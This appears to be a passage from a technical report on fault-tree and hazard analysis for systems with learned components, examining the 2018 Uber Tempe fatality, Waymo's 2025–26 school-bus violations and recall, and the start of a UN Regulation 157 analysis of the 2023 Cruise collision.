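The gate gives more protection if doctors and software miss different tumours. Suppose the software misses 5 tumours in 100, and doctors reading the scans without it miss 10 in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss about 5 tumours in 1,000. But a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. If doctors miss half of the tumours that the software misses, both miss 25 in 1,000, and the number could be higher if doctors look less carefully at scans on which the software has marked nothing.

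There is also some reason to doubt the scores. An occurrence score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01 per cent and a 10 means one above 5 per cent, so a tenfold difference in score represents at least a 500-fold difference in frequency. Mercolli and colleagues question whether it makes sense to multiply the scores, and warn readers not to reuse their generic numbers in a real analysis.

Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, mapped 24 studies that applied one or both of these methods to systems with AI components, and compared their scope and maturity. They concluded that the field needed more evidence from evaluations of its proposed methods. The examples above support this conclusion, since the underwater vehicle ran in a simulator and the hospital's scores were illustrative. A persuasive evaluation would resemble the comparison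 of HAZOP and STPA at the fertiliser plant. Analysts would fill in their tables for a learned component using only what its developers knew before release, and someone would later check whether the tables included the failures that occurred in service.

### What "the detector misses the object" leaves out

Including "the detector misses the object" as a basic event in the fault tree is useful because it shows which hazards a miss can lead to and which safeguards stand in between. It also proves that the designers foresaw this class of failure, which is enough to justify a safeguard that works whatever causes the miss. One such safeguard is for the vehicle to keep its distance whenever the detector is uncertain, but this works only if the detector is uncertain when it is wrong.

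The event does not record the condition that causes the miss, which matters most when the same condition also disables a safeguard. The underwater vehicle avoids obstacles by measuring depth with a stereo camera, and silt would impair both the detector and the depth measurement. Suppose that silt is present 1 per cent of the time, and that each of the two misses half of all objects in silt and one in a thousand otherwise. Each then has an average miss rate of about 0.006. An engineer who enters 0.006 twice under an AND gate gets a joint miss about once in 28,000 objects. The correct answer is once in 400, because nearly all the joint misses happen in silt.

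A more accurate average would not help, since 0.006 is already exactly right for each of them. The error comes from averaging before applying the gate. The engineer should calculate the whole tree once for silt and once for clear water, then take the weighted sum of the two results. The cells of Dong and colleagues would suit this well if there were a few large, named ones, such as "silt", instead of thousands of tiny ones.

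This also makes using the vehicle's existing sonar as a third safeguard look better than improving the detector. Halving the detector's miss rate in silt would reduce joint misses from one in 400 to about one in 800. If the sonar missed one object in 20 regardless of water conditions, adding it would reduce joint misses to about one in 8,000. The sonar would also help in conditions that blind both cameras but that nobody had thought to list.

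## The Uber test-vehicle collision in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car with a learned component struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system and was testing on a fixed route. An ATG operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, calls Herzberg's death the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle.

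The car's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. An analyst drawing a fault tree for such a car would probably begin with a different failure, in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

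### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained the SUV's recorded data from ATG. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the system's labels for Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | SUV's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
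|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
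| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and fully in its way |

The SUV was slowing down at the end because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predicted path changed with the label. The software gave each object a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. The software therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. Whenever a label lasted a little longer, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling up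 the next lane.

The pedestrian's earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision. She was about 10 feet from the median when first detected, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left through lane, which by the board's measurements began about 20 feet from the median. She was therefore moving at nearly 6 feet a second, a brisk walking pace. At that speed she would be about 42 feet from the median at impact, within the SUV's lane, which ran from about 33 to 47 feet. The SUV was still 243 feet away when she entered the left lane, and it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet without exceeding ATG's braking limits.

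At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software classified the situation as an emergency, which ATG defined as one that required harder or more abrupt braking than the software's limits allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check whether the hazard was real or to let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of this delay. After the delay, the software would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact. ATG told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

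Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The reduction would have been small because ATG limited how abruptly the brakes could come on, so they needed more than a second to reach full force. ATG quadrupled this limit after the crash, and under the new limit immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

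The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg and braked afterwards. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at that time.

### Learned parts and written rules

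The NTSB mentions machine learning only in passing and does not describe how ATG built the classifier, which turned lidar, radar and camera data into a label. The classifier was almost certainly the learned component. The other parts of the software that the board describes in detail were hand-written rules, including the rule that discarded earlier positions, the goals attached to each label, the one-second delay and the limits on braking.

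The board gives two different explanations for the wrong labels. In its account of the facts, it states that the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. In its analysis, it attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

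If the second explanation is right, giving pedestrians a goal of crossing the road would not by itself have saved Herzberg, because the software would have given that goal only to objects it had labelled as pedestrians. The missing allowance for jaywalkers would then have played little part in her death, and the rule that discarded her earlier positions would have mattered much more. An engineer could find out which explanation is right by checking whether the classifier's output depended on how close an object was to a crosswalk, but the board does not report that anyone did.

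### A fault tree for the collision

With "SUV hits a pedestrian" as the top event, the board's findings fit under an AND gate with five inputs:

- A person crosses in front of the SUV.
- The driving software does not avoid her, because the classifier keeps changing its label (learned), AND each change erases her earlier positions (written rule), AND the software does not brake hard in a late emergency (written rule).
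- Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking does not act, because ATG has switched it off (engineering decision).
- The operator does not act in time, because she is looking at her phone.
- No second operator notices the danger or keeps the first one attentive, because ATG has removed that post (management decision).

There is some evidence that removing any one of the three middle inputs would have been enough. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or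 slowed considerably before hitting it.

ATG replayed the sensor data through a new version of its software, which labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because ATG's engineers already knew which case the software had to pass, this result is weaker evidence that they had solved the general problem.

According to the board, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The SUV was leaving a bend when the system first detected Herzberg, so even a careful driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The driver could then have waited up to 1.9 seconds and still stopped in time with full braking. When police tested visibility at the site four nights later, an officer driving the SUV at 5 mph saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet, though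 the officer driving was looking for someone in the road.

The evidence for the second operator is weaker. That person's main job was to record unusual events on a laptop, and nobody tested how often such a person noticed a hazard the driver had missed.

The missing risk assessment was a common cause of several of these inputs. ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, without experience in that field. ATG had a separate reason for each decision that removed a safeguard. It switched off Volvo's braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. It delayed emergency braking because of false alarms, and it moved to one operator per car so that it could run more cars. Each decision might have been acceptable if the other safeguards had remained in place,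 but ATG had no safety expert whose sole job was to consider the decisions together.

Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, partly defended the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking. Writing from press coverage before the board published its report, he pointed out that engineers who leave two safety systems running must analyse every way they could interact, which can be an enormous task. That is a good reason not to run both without analysis. But when ATG resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's commands would take priority, so the task was evidently manageable.

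The software and the operator were not independent safeguards. Operators pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. This operator looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads. An analyst who assumed that an operator would fail to respond to one emergency in 100 would have underestimated the rate for this trip by a factor of at least 30, and improving the software might have raised that rate further.

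### Why the board named the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included ATG's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

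The board does not explain this ranking, but its analysis suggests a reason. It expected a system under development to make mistakes, so it treated the wrong labels as a normal condition of testing. ATG relied on the operator to guard against those mistakes. She had been trained for the job, had a clear view and enough time, and was breaking a rule against using phones. The board took the probable cause to be the failure of the last safeguard that should have worked. It counted the company's decisions as contributing factors because they had made that safeguard less reliable and removed its backups.

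The board used a different stop rule when it considered prevention. It made six recommendations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to ATG. It addressed none to operators. If one operator had been dismissed, the next would still have had to do the same task alone. The recommendations point to a different root cause, weak risk management by the company and by the authorities that let it test.

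On his website, Visual Expert, Green asks why the board did not follow its argument about complacency to its conclusion. He argues that circumstances created by others influenced the operator's actions, and that Arizona, ATG and Herzberg were all better placed to prevent the death. The objection has some force, since prosecutors charged the operator while Uber, by his account, escaped all liability. But complacency does not fully explain her conduct. She put on a television show before setting off, which is different from letting her attention drift because she was tired or bored. On an earlier lap, she had also looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, which the board called deliberate.

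ATG also had direct evidence of this kind of behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones, although it seldom checked its camera footage unless someone had reported a problem. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. In September and October 2017, it moved to one operator per car.

### The same crash in a management tree

Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, reached a different result from much the same facts. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) published it in 2026. The study uses a management oversight and risk tree (MORT), a standard fault tree from 1973. For every accident, analysts go through the same branches, such as supervision, technical information, risk policy and design, and mark each item as adequate or "less than adequate". Appicharla combined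 MORT with research on how mental shortcuts distort judgement.

The barriers he lists as inadequate include federal policy on automated vehicles, federal safety standards, Arizona's oversight, ATG's engineering, and ATG's training and monitoring of operators. He acknowledges that the operator failed to stay vigilant, but criticises the assumption that a person can reliably oversee an automated system. He thinks policymakers and engineers did not consider human and organisational factors because of biases such as a tendency to overlook what is out of sight. He concludes that the board's recommendations do not address risks from the wider combination of people, organisations and technology.

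This stop rule favours explanations that blame management. An analyst who works through a tree full of management branches will find management failures in almost any accident, because almost any organisation could have done more. Appicharla's explanations in terms of bias are also hard to check. He worked from published documents and did not interview the people whose judgement he describes, and anyone can attach the name of a bias to a decision once it has turned out badly. He warns that accident reports limit what later analysts can know, and that hindsight distorts their judgement.

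Appicharla's criticism of how the board treated the learned component is much stronger. The board did not examine why the classifier kept changing its label or whether the training data lacked similar cases, and he found no sign that it had asked ATG for this information. He makes the same complaint about the outside team that reviewed ATG's safety culture. Both inquiries were thorough, but they treated the classifier's behaviour as a basic event and did not investigate its causes.

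To prevent this kind of crash at ATG, the board probably did not need to know why the labels kept changing. Software that keeps an object's earlier positions can predict a collision whatever the reason for the changes, and a second braking system does not depend on the labels. The cause mattered more to other developers. If the classifier's training data had included too few people pushing bicycles, they could have checked their own data for the same omission. If the fault lay in how ATG combined its three kinds of sensor, they would have needed a different check.

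*Models and methods for collision analysis* compared eight methods using this crash, as part of a project to develop a road-collision investigation branch in Britain. One was AcciMap, a diagram of the events, decisions and actions of everyone involved, from the people at the scene to governments. Stanton used it in *Actor Map and AcciMap* to shift attention from the driver and the pedestrian to the wider influences that made the collision possible. Like MORT, AcciMap covers far more than the car, but its analysts have to find the connections themselves instead of working through a fixed list.

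These analyses give compatible accounts of the last six seconds but start from different assumptions. The board took the classifier's mistakes as given when it named a probable cause, while Appicharla took it as given that people monitor machines badly. Either choice is reasonable for someone trying to improve the remaining safeguards, but neither explains the classifier's mistakes.

### Was the collision foreseeable?

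ATG had foreseen this kind of collision. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during automated driving, "routinely" according to one passage of the board's report and "occasionally" according to another. Yet the designers of the software's path prediction had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

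The NTSB is inconsistent about whether ATG anticipated the risks or only should have. In its analysis, the board writes that pedestrians crossing away from junctions "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city. Its formal finding, however, is that ATG did not adequately manage "the anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations. The training course is evidence that ATG did anticipate jaywalkers. But the finding also covers the system's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and the board cites no document from before the crash showing that anyone at ATG anticipated that failure.

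The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across this stretch of road at night, away from a crosswalk. At the board's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours in June 2018, along about 500 feet of the road without pavements. The count shows that people used the area on foot, but not how many crossed the road. The board warned that a nearby musical event had probably inflated the count, perhaps considerably. ATG did not have this figure in March, because the city had not yet done the count.

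The crash record for this part of the road was of little use in predicting how safely ATG's automated driving system would handle pedestrians. It listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. Even if only 20 people a day had walked there, that would make about 73,000 over the decade, so human drivers evidently coped well with them. But those drivers knew that a person in the road might keep walking, whereas ATG's system discarded a person's past movement whenever it reclassified them. ATG's own record was no more useful. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in its automated fleet involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

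The street layout was better evidence that pedestrians might cross there. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs telling people not to cross, two of which faced northbound traffic. Cities usually put up such signs only where people are tempted to cross. It was harder to foresee that the bicycle would cause classification problems, but a HAZOP team might well have thought of it by asking what the classifier would do with an object that belonged to two categories. Ladkin believed that a decent hazard study would have caught both the unsuitable categories and the loss of tracking history.

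Nobody could have foreseen the specific sequence of labels the system gave the pedestrian, which alternated between vehicle and other, then changed to bicycle, other and bicycle again. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went too far when he wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". His claim about the general danger was better supported, since more than 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between junctions.

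ATG did not need to foresee that sequence of labels to prevent the crash. Any object whose label kept changing would have lost its history in the same way. People had written the rule that discarded the history, and they could read it. A reviewer could have found the danger by asking what the software would do if the classifier kept changing an object's label. This would not have required examining the network or listing strange inputs.

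## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Uber's path prediction did not allow for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A stopped school bus is harder for robotaxi designers to overlook, because traffic law specifically covers it. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Passing it then is illegal in all 50 states, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses*.

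Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, designed its cars to stop for school buses. In the 2025–26 school year, some of its cars in Austin and Atlanta failed to stop or drove off too early. The failures continued after Waymo had identified a cause, updated every car and filed a recall. Waymo reported in January 2026 that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

Waymo had plainly foreseen the hazard, so the more useful question is whether it found the root cause. Removing a root cause is supposed to prevent a recurrence, so whether the failure recurs after the repair is a test of Waymo's analysis.

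### Violations before and after the update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its investigators thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

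Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where the school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November 2025, the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The Robot Report, citing the district's letter, describes one in which a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

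Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. The district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. But Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the cars involved may still have been running the old version. That cannot explain a violation on 1 December, when every car had the update and one still passed a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

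Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

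### The cause in the recall report

Waymo explained the failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. An older feature of the software moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The remedy gives staying stopped for a school bus with active signals a higher priority than clearing the way.

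No part had broken. The old feature worked as intended, and the new predictions may well have been better on average than the old ones. Waymo does not state whether the prediction method used machine learning, though developers usually train such methods on recorded traffic.

The conflict was visible in the design, because a school bus that is loading children is a priority vehicle that other drivers must not "help" by driving past it. A HAZOP team that asked what would happen if the car misjudged whether it was blocking a bus would have had a good chance of finding the problem. But the feature had caused no known trouble of this kind before August, and the engineers who changed the predictions may have had no reason to think about it. Process plants use a procedure called management of change, which requires engineers to check what else relies on a part before they alter it. The untested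 catalyst at Moerdijk was also a failure to make this kind of check.

Waymo says the behaviour occurred only in software released from 20 August up to the 5 November version. It dates the first known event to 22 September and links 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. Even if all 12 were in Austin, seven of the district's first 19 violations remain unexplained, although some of the seven may not have led to a citation.

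Other counts begin earlier than Waymo's. The Austin videos begin in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The new software did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Neither article dates every violation. If any happened before the August release, it had a different cause, which the recall could not have removed.

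### What a root-cause report would have added

Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" field blank. The explanation above comes from the field that describes the defect. The equivalent at Buncefield would have been to report that the lever on the switch was down, but the investigators there went on to ask why the padlock was missing.

| A root-cause report would explain | What Waymo wrote |
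|---|---|
| What the software did | It treated the car as blocking a bus and moved off |
| Which change exposed the fault | New predictions in the 20 August release |
| Why testing of that release missed the fault | Nothing |
| Why the repair took eight weeks from the first known event | Dates of decisions, without reasons |
| How engineers tested the repair | "Successful validation" |
| How often the cars met stopped buses, and how often they failed | 12 citations, no number of encounters |
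| What part remote workers play | Nothing |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a recall report is a short legal notice. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week earlier, NHTSA had asked for most of the missing material: the causal factors, the failure mechanism, every relevant test, every relevant design change since March 2020, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and the criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may proceed. Waymo had until 20 January to answer, but by then it had already chosen a remedy for the one mechanism it had found.

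### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The day was clear and dry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

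An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the software: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human-driven car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

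Human error is a defensible root cause, because the agent answered a factual question incorrectly and a correct answer would presumably have kept the car where it was. An investigator who looks no further will recommend better training for agents or a second person to check their answers. The NTSB took a similar view of the operator in Tempe. However, the NTSB's preliminary account of this incident does not describe what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or how many such questions agents handle in a shift. Without those facts, it is hard to tell whether the agent was careless or the task was impossible.

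A perception engineer would ask why the car needed help at all. The bus was showing all its signals in daylight, and if the software had recognised them with confidence, the car would not have had to ask a person in Michigan, who answered wrongly. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, which might confuse a classifier, and the software may have treated the other cars driving past as evidence that the bus was not loading. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the question, but the board gives only the order of events. The remedy for uncertain perception is more data on buses and their lights, and Waymo had begun collecting some in December.

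The design of the question is a third candidate, and probably the most useful one. The wording combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A single "No" from one person was also enough to release the car, even though a wrong "No" sends it past children, while a wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting for perhaps half a minute.

Suppose remote agents wrongly answer "No" to one in 200 questions about buses with active signals, and the fleet sends 200 such questions a week. On average, one car a week will pass a stopped bus, even if everything else works. A second agent would cut this to about once in four years if the two made mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same poor picture will often make the same mistake. A safer design would keep the car stopped until its sensors detected the arm folding in or the bus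 moving away, and would allow an override only after a long wait, in case the bus had broken down. This works regardless of why the software was unsure or the agent was wrong. It would block some traffic, which remote assistance is partly meant to prevent.

All three explanations fit the facts, and removing any one of the causes would probably have prevented this violation. None of them is the cause in the recall report, where the software moved the car on its own because it calculated that the car was in the way. On 12 January, it moved the car after a person had in effect told it that there was no reason to wait. The new rule to stay stopped for a bus with active signals could not help once the software had accepted that the signals were not active.

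In a fault tree with "car passes a loading school bus" at the top, the two mechanisms are separate inputs to an OR gate, so either one alone can cause the violation. The January violation shows that the fault Waymo repaired was not the root cause of the hazard, but the update may still have worked as Waymo intended and removed the first mechanism completely.

### What a period without citations can show

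The early figures from Austin do not show whether the update helped. Before the update, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Its total rose by five between 20 November and mid-January. If the schools were closed for three of those eight weeks, that is one violation per school week. If the rate had stayed at 1.5 a week, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer violations in five weeks.

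Waymo's later record is much better evidence. Austin probably had about 20 weeks of school from the end of March to early November 2026, and at the old rate the cars would have passed about 30 stopped buses. If Waymo is right that it received no citations in that period, something improved a great deal.

It is hard to conclude from a lack of citations that the problem is solved. A remaining fault that caused an average of one violation every 20 school weeks would produce none in 20 weeks more than a third of the time. Citations also require someone or something to record the violation. Austin has a camera on every bus, but Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on observers catching a car in the act. In a city without bus cameras, a year without citations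 may be very weak evidence of a fix.

A clean record also doesn't show which change produced it. The November release included other changes to how the cars behave around buses, and Waymo has since made what it calls "significant improvements". It might have altered the instructions to remote agents, retrained a classifier or kept cars away from certain streets. Each would reduce citations in Austin, but avoiding certain streets there would not reduce them in other cities.

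Software updates can also invalidate earlier test results. Replacing a worn valve leaves the rest of a plant unchanged, but retraining a network to handle one kind of bus can change its response to others. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and a release the next month introduced a fault that, by Waymo's account, had never appeared before. Koopman likewise argues that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how this version would behave around school buses.

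Engineers can check part of the remedy by reading it. The rule that waiting outranks clearing the way is presumably written down somewhere. But the rule applies only when the software recognises active signals, and that depends on inputs nobody can list. A test in early December shows how little a small sample of them proves. The Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, and afterwards its transport director counted another two or three violations. (Waymo described the session as data collection, so it may never have been meant as a pass-or-fail test.)

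Waymo could learn more from the events that precede violations than from the violations. It could count how often a car calculates that it is blocking a stopped bus, how often it sends an agent a question about one, and how often the agent's answer conflicts with what the cameras show a few seconds later. These events should be far more common than illegal passes, so a change in their rate would show up sooner. Regulators and school districts mostly see citations, but Waymo has the data, since its own monitoring found the event of 22 September, which had not led to a citation.

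### Whether the cars are better than human drivers

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that Waymo was confident they did so better than people, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. He said human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. On 12 January, the Waymo car was the only one of the six known to have stopped at all, which fits his argument. But the board chose that incident because a Waymo car was in it, so it can't be used to compare violation rates.

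The same cameras record all drivers, which allows a fairer comparison. They now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the district, or about 195 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week was about one in 130 of these. Its cars were therefore better than average in autumn 2025 only if they made up more than one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, which seems a large share for a robotaxi fleet in a big city. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, which would mean its cars made up about one in 1,300 of those vehicles. The number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus would show how they compared, and NHTSA has asked for it. If there have truly been no citations since March, the cars could now be better than human drivers, even though they were worse in autumn 2025.

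Waymo also argues that its violations are less dangerous because the sensors keep scanning for pedestrians while the car passes. This is plausible for a child in view, but the law requires drivers to stop mainly because a child they cannot see may step out from in front of the bus. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Blad reports that she had minor injuries. If Waymo's model is right, the car did better than a person would have, but it still could not see her in time to avoid hitting her.

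The district had asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Its best argument is its overall record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Peña put injury crashes involving pedestrians at 12 times fewer than for human drivers. If that is right, removing the cars for eight hours a day would shift passengers to vehicles that injure more people.

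That argument works against a complete shutdown but not against smaller restrictions. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using existing bus-tracking apps to route cars away from buses. Waymo accepted similar restrictions in two other recalls in 2026. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on the cars' tendency to drive into flooded roads, and it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. With the school buses, it relied on the software update and kept the cars running at school hours while the district's count continued to rise.

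## The UN rule on foreseeable collisions, applied to the Cruise collision of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered severe injuries.

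Cruise's staff thought nobody could have planned for the 2023 collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that they used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. UN Regulation 157 provides a test for arguments of this kind. It requires certain automated cars to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it defines part of that phrase numerically. The regulation did not bind Cruise, because the United States does not apply it and it covers only roads closed to pedestrians. Applying it anyway gives a fairly clear answer on whether the dragging was foreseeable and preventable, and shows what the answer depends on for the first impact.

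### A careful driver in numbers

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane without input from the driver. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and an amendment two years later raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph).

An annex to *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) gives guidance on which collisions an automated system must avoid. It describes three dangerous situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane (perhaps revealing a stopped car), or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. For each situation, engineers simulate a skilled and attentive driver who can brake but not steer away. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable, and the system must avoid it too.

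| What the simulated driver does | Value |
|---|---|
| Starts to perceive a danger | When the other vehicle's centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, or the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s² |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Begins to brake | 0.75 seconds later |
| Reaches full braking | 0.6 seconds later, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity |

This driver does not slow down for the first 1.15 seconds. At 60 km/h the car travels about 19 metres in that time and needs about 42 metres in total to stop. By varying the speeds and gaps, engineers can calculate in which cut-ins the driver would avoid a collision.

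The main text also has a formula for cut-ins. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h moves in ahead of a system driving at 60 km/h. The system must avoid a collision if, when the car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line, the gap is more than about 4.5 metres and the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

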